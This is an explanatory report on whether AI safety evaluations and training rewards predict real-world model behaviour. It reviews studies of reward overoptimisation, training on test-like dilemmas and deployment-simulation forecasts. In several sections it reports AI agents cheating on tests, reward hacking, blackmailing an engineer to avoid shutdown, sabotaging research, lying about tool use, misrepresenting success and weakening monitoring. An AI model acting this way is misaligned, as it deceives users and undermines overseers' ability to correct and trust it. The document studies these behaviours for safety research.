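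That could be because they are more honest, or because they cheat in ways the scoring does not catch, and a low rate from a single test cannot show which. METR raised the second possibility in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that the model's misconduct was fairly easy to see, and warned that far fewer visible problems in a later model could be a reason for more concern, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

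Results from other tests are mixed. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier release than the model at the top of Gray Swan's ranking, carried out forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI simulated the scenario and turned off the filters that normally block such activity, so the rate measures what the model would attempt rather than what customers would see.

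How often an AI agent cheats can depend as much on its setting as on the model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anything from their teammates. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A cheating rate measured on agents working alone may therefore poorly predict how often the same model cheats in a team.

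Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it hard for a developer to train on the exact items. But the tracker describes what it measures, and Faisal reports that the results for each environment are public. A developer who hasn't seen the private scenarios could still write similar ones, such as more tasks with shared storage, and train a model to behave well in them. If the model learned only to leave other teams' files alone, the developer would have exploited the score rather than used it to make the model more careful in other situations too.

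Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. If a private evaluation used the same scenarios as the tracker, a developer could use the results to choose which version of a model to release. That would put the tracker under optimisation pressure even if the developer did no training on the scenarios.

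An agent can also get a cheating rate of zero by giving up on every task, so readers need to consider the rate alongside the share of tasks the agent completes honestly. Gray Swan could test whether models with low rates generally avoid cheating by adding kinds of scenarios that developers have had no chance to prepare for and comparing each model's results on the old and new ones.

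## What happens when a measure becomes a training reward

A developer who wants an agent to cheat less could make the cheating rate part of its reward, so that runs with no detected cheating score higher. Training would then make the agent more likely to repeat whatever it did in those runs, whether it followed the rules or broke them in a way the detector missed.

### How training turns a score into behaviour

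A language model chooses each word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm compares the scores of these answers and makes the above-average ones more likely and the rest less likely. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained models this way with five answers to each of 600 prompts, so each model learned from only 3,000 of its own answers.

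The algorithm uses only the scores, so it reinforces an answer that exploits the measure just as it reinforces a good one, and more strongly if the exploit scores higher. Suppose a model summarises contracts. A vague summary scores 0 points and an accurate one scores 1. A summary that cites invented clause numbers scores 3, because the reward model has learned to associate precise references with careful work. Out of every thousand summaries, the untrained model writes 899 vague ones, 100 accurate ones and one with invented clause numbers. Suppose also that each round of training doubles a summary's relative frequency for every point it scores.

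| Rounds of training | Accurate summaries | Summaries with invented clauses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 18% | 0.7% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 29% | 5% | 0.43 |
| 3 | 36% | 23% | 1.06 |
| 4 | 24% | 62% | 2.11 |
| 5 | 9% | 89% | 2.75 |

Accurate summaries become more common for three rounds and then become rarer. The average reward keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward will think the summaries are still improving.

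A researcher who validated the reward beforehand could easily have missed the problem. If they had compared the scores with human judgements on 500 of the original summaries, there would have been a 61% chance that none contained an invented clause. The scores would then have matched the human ranking perfectly.

Training can also lead to answers that the original model would practically never have written. Once invented clauses are common, the model will sometimes add an invented court ruling too. If that scores 4 points, training will reinforce it. A validation set drawn from the original model's answers would almost certainly contain no answers like this.

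The search is limited because training of this kind can only reinforce answers that the model produces. Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a safety buffer: a model that hardly ever gives harmful advice provides little of it to reinforce. They contrast it with an earlier method that collected 160 conversations at a time and trained on the ten best and ten worst, so a rare harmful strategy could be reinforced if it scored well. The buffer also weakens as training gets longer, because rare answers have more chances to appear. Even the untrained model would produce about three summaries with invented clauses in 3,000.

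### Reward models under increasing pressure

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before the answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies for it. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

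The experiments used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so it optimises without changing the model's parameters. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

The researchers fitted a curve to the gold score for each method. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original models. The gain in gold score was close to

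*d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and

*d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here *α* sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and *β* sets how quickly further optimisation erodes the improvement. Both depend on the proxy and the method. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the gain from best-of-*n* sampling peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. The gain would fall to zero at *d* = 5, but that would take roughly 200 billion answers, so in practice best-of-*n* sampling is a fairly gentle way to use a flawed reward model.

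The researchers chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve from data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the curve then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They trust the reinforcement learning curve less near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty during training did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model, so its effect was much like that of stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

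They attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, since optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. Their experiment uses a gold model in place of people, so it leaves out the mistakes people sometimes make by preferring an answer that merely looks good.

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's verdicts. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

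Collecting more comparisons helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit on the gain in true reward for a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution. In standard deviations, the gain is at most

√(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*))),

where *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is 0.01, then 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.3, and 300,000 comparisons allow at most 4.2. Five hundred times as much data does not even double the limit. With the larger dataset, increasing *K* beyond 8.7 cannot raise the limit any further, although it can still make the answers worse.

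Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters. As *M* grew from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score each proxy could achieve rose almost exactly in line with the square root of log *M*. For the smallest proxies, log *M* itself fitted about as well, but growth in proportion to *M* clearly did not. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a language model on the reward. They also used the gold scores to find the best stopping point, which a developer with only the proxy could not do.

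### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better model

Developers usually validate a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred in a pair. This is a test of predictive validity. If accuracy also predicted which reward model would train the best language model, developers could choose one without training a language model with each.

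*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) provides evidence against this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on a reward model of this kind. Among the best reward models, those that scored higher on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark, tended to produce worse language models.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why an accurate reward model can train a language model slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order in which the reward model ranks answers, but training also depends on how far apart their scores are. Suppose a language model usually writes one of three answers, whose true values are 0, 0.5 and 1. A reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and gives very high or very low scores only to answers that the language model almost never writes. It ranks the three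 perfectly, but the best answer scores barely above average, so each training step changes the language model very little.

Reward variance is the spread of scores over a model's likely answers. The researchers prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement, and this bound grows as the variance shrinks. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the bound is ten times higher.

They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a high-quality reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained proxies, the squeezed reward and the true reward.

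| Reward | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on Pythia's answers | 66% | 63% | 0.63 |
| Proxy trained on an equal mixture | 64% | 76% | 0.56 |
| Proxy trained only on dataset answers | 59% | 76% | 0.31 |
| True reward, squeezed together | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |

The squeezed reward improved Pythia much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one proxy worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. The highest correlation, 0.94, was with an average of reward variance and overall accuracy.

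The negative correlation does not show that accuracy does harm, because the experiment had few reward models and one was deliberately both accurate and slow. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ with other reward models. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, because the true reward levels off sooner with a proxy and may then fall. Proxies that were accurate on the dataset but inaccurate on Pythia's own answers trained Pythia badly and tended to cause reward hacking. A developer who validated proxies only on the dataset would have chosen the wrong ones.

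The best reward model also depends on the language model being trained. When the researchers trained several language models with four public reward models, none of the reward models was best for every language model. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but not the largest rise in the true reward.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared selection and training more directly in *RewardBench 2*. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones. They had each of 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers to questions on mathematics, coding and other subjects. The benchmark score predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. This makes sense because selection depends only on how a reward model ranks the answers, and Razin and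 colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-*n* sampling.

In training, however, a higher score on RewardBench 2 did not reliably mean a better result. Malik and colleagues trained one language model with 17 different reward models and tested it on nine other benchmarks, where it had averaged 54.1 before training. Very low RewardBench 2 scores roughly predicted poor results, but suitable reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well, raising the average to around 60. Performance fell sharply when the reward model had started from a different model than the one being trained, or had learned from a different set of prompts. In those cases, some of RewardBench 2's top scorers brought little or no improvement.

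They conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training, and advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself. Their results may understate the damage from long training because they reported the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from each run. Accuracy seems to be a good guide for choosing among answers, but only a rough one for choosing a training reward.

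### Training on cases that resemble the test

Safety training raises the same problem when developers train a model on situations like those in a safety evaluation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic with three fictional scenarios that offer an AI agent an unethical way to reach its goal. In one, the agent learns from company emails that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it can use for blackmail. The other two give the agent chances to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime.

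Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas, had the model respond and kept only the responses in which it resisted temptation. In most of their experiments, they trained the model to imitate selected responses, without a reward, though they say using the same prompts in reinforcement learning had similar effects.

| Added training data | Approximate size | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
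|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

A token is a word or part of a word. For the second row, the researchers also tried choosing responses by their score from the reward model Anthropic used for its ordinary training. This worked even less well. They suspect the score was a poor measure of behaviour in such situations.

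Kutasov and colleagues got the third row by adding instructions that prompted the model to think about honesty, rules and human oversight, then removing the instructions before training on its responses. Test scores improved greatly, but training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate, broader set of automated audits. They consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much.

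The advice data carried over better. In these conversations, a person faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice, so they are quite unlike the tests. Yet training on them lowered the test score as much as training on a dataset 28 times the size, made up of dilemmas like those in the tests. The model also did better on the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. Before training, Claude had rewritten each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

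Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern, although they also differ in many other ways. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. The test therefore no longer distinguishes these models, even though they behave differently elsewhere.

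Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the documents did not describe the test. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

OpenAI has had less success with training on documents. In its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in closely related situations, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they suggest that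 good results at one company may not carry over to another.

### Side effects of a flawed reward

A flawed reward can also change a model's behaviour beyond the task. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that learned to exploit rewards in environments used for real training, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to Eshuijs and colleagues' summary, the models became more generally misaligned, both on safety evaluations and in realistic agent tasks. More varied safety training reduced the effect, as did "inoculation prompting", which tells a model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable in that setting, so that it is less likely to connect the exploit with misconduct in general.

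Eshuijs and colleagues caution that this work is hard to repeat because it used a proprietary model and gave limited detail about the training. They used 11 open models with up to 14 billion parameters in their own experiments. The reward was a second model's prediction of how satisfied a user would be. Half the simulated users were easy to please with harmful advice, such as encouragement to take up smoking, and the other half were more cautious. The researchers measured how much more harmful the trained model's responses were for the first group.

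Larger models were less harmful when acting as life coaches (the correlation between size and harm was −0.84) but more harmful when giving advice as general assistants (+0.81). The reward never required harmful advice, since a response could also score highly through a warm tone or attention to the user's circumstances. As life coaches, the larger models mostly found these safer ways to please users.

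Scores on safety benchmarks mostly failed to predict which models would learn to do harm. Scores on a benchmark for resistance to jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, had correlations with harm of between −0.09 and 0.21 in the three settings. The exception was a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Models that did better on it gave less harmful advice as general assistants, with a correlation of −0.87. With only 11 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance, so the other benchmarks may have predictive value that this experiment could not detect. But a good safety score before training is weak evidence about what a model will learn from a flawed reward.

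Researchers have also found that a monitor of a model's written reasoning can lose its value when developers use its verdicts as a reward.

### When training on a measure improves the target

Training on an imperfect measure often improves the target. The gold score in the 2022 OpenAI experiments rose before it fell, and suitable reward models in Malik and colleagues' study improved a language model on nine benchmarks that were not part of the reward. In the simulations by Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward rose and then fell in only about a fifth of cases. It is therefore unreasonable to reject every training reward just because someone could exploit it.

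The results depend heavily on how far the training goes. In the contract example, a developer who stopped after three rounds would have more than three times as many accurate summaries as at the start, though nearly a quarter of all summaries would contain invented clauses. To know when to stop, the developer would need to measure accuracy separately from the reward, for example by having lawyers check a sample of summaries after each round.

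Those checks could also provide data for a new reward model, trained on the answers the language model now writes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* estimates the benefit of repeating this process. If developers divide the same total distance *d* into *k* equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by *βd* log *k*, or about 2.8 for *β* = 0.2, *d* = 10 and four stages. The formula assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same at every stage, which the researchers did not test, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of stages. New comparisons can't correct mistakes that the human judges keep making.

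Training is more likely to help when good behaviour is an easy way to earn the reward. In Eshuijs and colleagues' experiment, the larger models acting as life coaches had safe ways to please users. Varied training data may also help, because a trick that works in one situation is less likely to work in all of them. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat prompts, even though the model had no use for the tools. This made the model improve faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests, by a small but significant amount.

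Training on a safety score can also improve safety on tasks that the model has not seen. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models to handle legitimate requests that carry some risk, such as freeing up disk space without deleting important files. A second AI model scored recorded attempts at 72 tasks for safety, and training made the agents favour the safer attempts. The agents then became much safer on 72 other tasks, as judged by another AI model. About 84% of the improvement remained after further training for helpfulness.

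Plaut trained on a fixed set of attempts, so the agents had fewer chances to discover new exploits than they would in reinforcement learning. Plaut also changed both the tasks and the judge, so the agents are unlikely to have merely learned one evaluator's quirks. But safer agents were consistently less helpful, and differences in safety accounted for 77% of the variation in helpfulness. A developer who tracked only the safety score would have missed this loss of helpfulness. Training on the average of the two scores did not avoid the trade-off, even though some recorded attempts did well on both. An agent could do so by, for instance, looking up the relevant information and then offering the user clear options.

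In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents searched for training methods that would raise a model's scores on safety benchmarks without reducing its abilities. The best method for reducing deception also made the model safer in a separate audit of longer conversations, worked on a model 4.5 times larger and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. This is strong evidence that optimising a safety benchmark can sometimes improve more than the benchmark score. However, the paper cautions that such audits are only proxies for real-world behaviour, and that the experiment did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

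## How well safety evaluations predict behaviour in use

To test whether a safety evaluation predicts how a model behaves with real users, a researcher needs the model's score from before its release, a separate record of its behaviour afterwards, and enough models or kinds of behaviour to compare.

Suppose a developer tests ten models for how often they invent facts, then checks a random sample of each model's real conversations after release. If the models that invented the most facts in the test also did so in use, the test can help the developer choose between models. The developer could instead compare many kinds of failure in a single model, to see whether those common in the test were also common in use. A test that does well on this second comparison can still do badly on the first. For example, it might correctly show that every model invents facts more often than it makes threats,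 but not which model invents the fewest.

Few people can run such a study, because real conversations are private and developers usually cannot share them with outside researchers (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*). Outsiders are only starting to get closer access. In November 2026 the research organisation Transluce agreed to spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing how well the company's internal evaluations capture behaviours such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

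Serious failures are also uncommon. If a model makes a certain mistake in three replies out of 100,000, a sample of 100,000 replies has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. Showing that a new model makes the mistake twice as often takes several times as many replies. Developers often hold back models that do badly on their safety tests, so nobody learns how those models would have behaved in use. The released models may all have similar scores, which weakens any correlation between test scores and behaviour in use, as in the earlier example of a company whose training data hardly varied in quality.

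Data on real behaviour cannot always be used to test a safety evaluation's predictions. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, had an AI judge read 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In the public part of the data, the judge found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in 1.8% of sessions and of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. In sessions from Transluce's own staff, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%. Zhang warns against comparing models because each had worked on a different, non-random set of tasks, so a researcher could not use these rates to check a safety benchmark's ranking.

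Ordinary safety evaluations are not designed to forecast how often a model will fail in use. OpenAI notes that the people who design them usually have a particular failure in mind and choose situations where it has happened before. A model that fails on 10% of such prompts might fail on one real request in a thousand or one in a million.

Safety evaluations also have a logical limit, which Liu sets out formally in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*. If an auditor only tests agents in sessions shorter than an hour, an agent that is always careful could produce the same records as one that becomes reckless after an hour. No analysis of those records can distinguish the two, so the auditor has to assume something about how behaviour in short sessions carries over to long ones.

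### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026 by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a method that forecasts failure rates directly. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with a model already in use, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks the replies for each known kind of failure. If it finds hateful content in 25 out of 100,000 replies, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.

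A separate automatic audit looks for new kinds of failure. After release, the same graders check a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the observed rates with the forecasts.

They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying details and left out some kinds of conversation, including those with business customers, temporary chats and those with attached files. The table gives the results for six of the 20 kinds of failure they tracked in GPT-5.4. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

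| Kind of failure (per 100,000 replies) | Observed in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the observed rate. The forecast for lying about tools was especially good given that the rate had tripled since the previous model. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

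Across three releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But almost any sensible forecast would correlate well with the outcome, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

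Williams and colleagues used that assumption as one of their two baselines. The simulation was more accurate than this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Developers cannot make full use of this difference, because they don't know before release which rates will change.

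The other baseline was a conventional safety evaluation, OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which consists of real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. The comparison is therefore also a rare test of whether such an evaluation predicts behaviour in use. For nine kinds of forbidden content, the researchers checked whether a model that did worse on these prompts than its predecessor also did worse in use.

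| Correct forecasts of whether a rate would rise or fall | Simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 changes | 20 | 16 |
| The 13 changes by a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 | 7 |

Random guessing would get 13 or 14 of the 27 cases right. This comparison slightly understates how well Challenging Prompts did, because it counts three ties as errors. In those cases, no model had produced any extremist content on the test, so the scores predicted neither an increase nor a decrease. Excluding the ties, the evaluation was right in 16 of 24 cases, which is still weak evidence that a small change in a safety score reflects a change in real behaviour.

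To turn Challenging Prompts scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each kind of failure to the results of three earlier models, which is very few points for this purpose. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 and the simulation predicted 12.0, while the observed rate was 11.4. The simulation's prediction was closer than the line's for six of the nine kinds of content.

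The researchers publicly registered their predictions and statistical tests in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis later. They filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either baseline. The April forecasts did beat Challenging Prompts, but the team afterwards found errors in the baseline figures, and correcting them reduced the advantage. Williams and colleagues say nobody should treat the final result as confirmatory.

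### Where the forecasts went wrong

Such a forecast can fail because users start asking for different things or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Since the model and the requests were the same, any remaining difference had to come from the replay. Differences in the replay accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that its software for generating replies differed slightly from the live product's, and says it has since fixed this.

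The failure rates that the method tries to forecast also change over time. For a typical kind of failure, the rate varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusts its instructions to a model after release, and people use chatbots differently over the year, so a forecast may be right for one month and wrong for another.

A less visible weakness is that the same AI graders produce both the forecast and the observed rate. If a grader misses half the fabricated facts in both, the two figures will agree but both will be too low. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier work, but the study measures how well one set of grader verdicts predicts another. The study resembles the attempt to predict strokes from billing codes, although the graders do read what the model wrote.

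Replaying real conversations avoids one problem with artificial tests, which is that models can recognise them. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional evaluations.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots, because an agent may need files or websites that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could also cause the harm that the forecast is meant to prevent. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers instead had a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some online services. They then had another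 model try to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulation was run without these aids and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A person or a stronger model might still notice differences.

A replay of past conversations is likely to miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The audit for new kinds of failure has had little testing. It would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but the researchers already knew about that behaviour when they checked, and it was fairly common. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation among several methods, including fixed evaluations and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

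### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers could use the same method if they had realistic conversations to replay. Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the main study, tried it with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates in 19 categories with their best estimates from real use.

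The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. So a forecast of 20 failures per 100,000 replies could mean a real rate of anywhere from about 2 to 220. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from very rare ones, but not to tell whether a new model is 50% worse than the last.

They also ranked the five models within each category, which is closer to what someone choosing a model wants to know. The rankings from WildChat and from real use had an average correlation of 0.57. This is well above chance, but with five models, several pairs could still be in the wrong order. All five came from one developer, and the method might work less well for comparing models from different companies, whose users and safeguards differ.

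The forecasts were much worse for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Hiding the models' written reasoning from the grader, as an outside tester usually would have to, raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose much more for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without knowing what the model had been unsure about.

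### Models that did worse when tested

Many people expect a model to behave better than usual when it recognises a test, as drivers slow down near a speed camera. If models always did this, a safety score would at least set an upper limit on how safely they behave in use.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the reverse at OpenAI. They studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. They compared success rates in evaluations with those for similar decisions in production (real use). All six models did worse in the evaluations, some substantially.

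Hsu and Arnesen favour the explanation that models often guess wrongly what an evaluation is testing. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. Suppose an agent has to clear space on a server and finds a notice that staff should not delete a certain folder. The agent may delete the folder to finish the job if it decides that the exercise tests persistence, but will leave it alone if it decides that the exercise tests whether it respects notices. With a real user, it might not have considered that it was being tested at all.

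To check whether such beliefs affect behaviour, the researchers changed what they told the models. Stating that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions. This experiment is better evidence of a cause than the pattern across six models. It shows that beliefs about the objective can change a score, but not that they account for the whole gap. Evaluation writers also look for difficult cases, and it is hard to know whether a decision from real use is equally difficult.

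Another model may react differently to a plain announcement. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, reports a tentative test in which the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7% when the model was told that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The announcement also hinted at the objective, so the two results may be compatible.

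An evaluation that makes models look less safe than they are can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Suppose model A handles 80% of cases safely in the evaluation and 95% in use, while model B handles 85% and 90%. B scores higher in the evaluation, although A is safer in use. Applying the same correction to both scores, such as adding ten points, would not change their order. Telling both models the correct objective would not necessarily help either, because users don't announce what they are testing. OpenAI has started to track the gap between evaluation and use, which would let it see whether the gap is stable enough to correct for.

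Evaluations built from real failures may be more likely to predict behaviour in use. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after several incidents, and built new evaluations from the failures it had observed. It found that improving results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. If so, developers could use them to improve models as well as to predict behaviour. However, the company also introduced closer monitoring and further training at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the evaluations predicted.

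### What agreement between benchmarks can show

Researchers without records of real use often compare one benchmark with another. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and asked whether a developer could use one in place of another to rank models.

R-Judge tests whether a model can tell which records of agents at work are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo plant hostile instructions in the material an agent reads and check whether it follows them. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. Eighteen models had results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The table shows how the top model on each of these three benchmarks ranked on the other two. It also includes one model that did fairly well on all three. The R-Judge ranks are based on the average of a model's accuracy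 on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records.

| Model | Rank on AgentHarm | Rank on InjecAgent | Rank on R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Nova-Lite | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Which model ranks as safest depends on the benchmark. The benchmarks can disagree without any of them being faulty, since a model can be good at resisting hostile instructions and bad at recognising danger in someone else's work. Llama-3.1-8B may rank first partly because it lacks the skill to complete harmful tasks. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses.

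Small samples can show patterns that disappear in larger ones. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found that those that did well on AgentHarm tended to mistake safe records for unsafe ones on R-Judge. The correlation of −0.64 suggested a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

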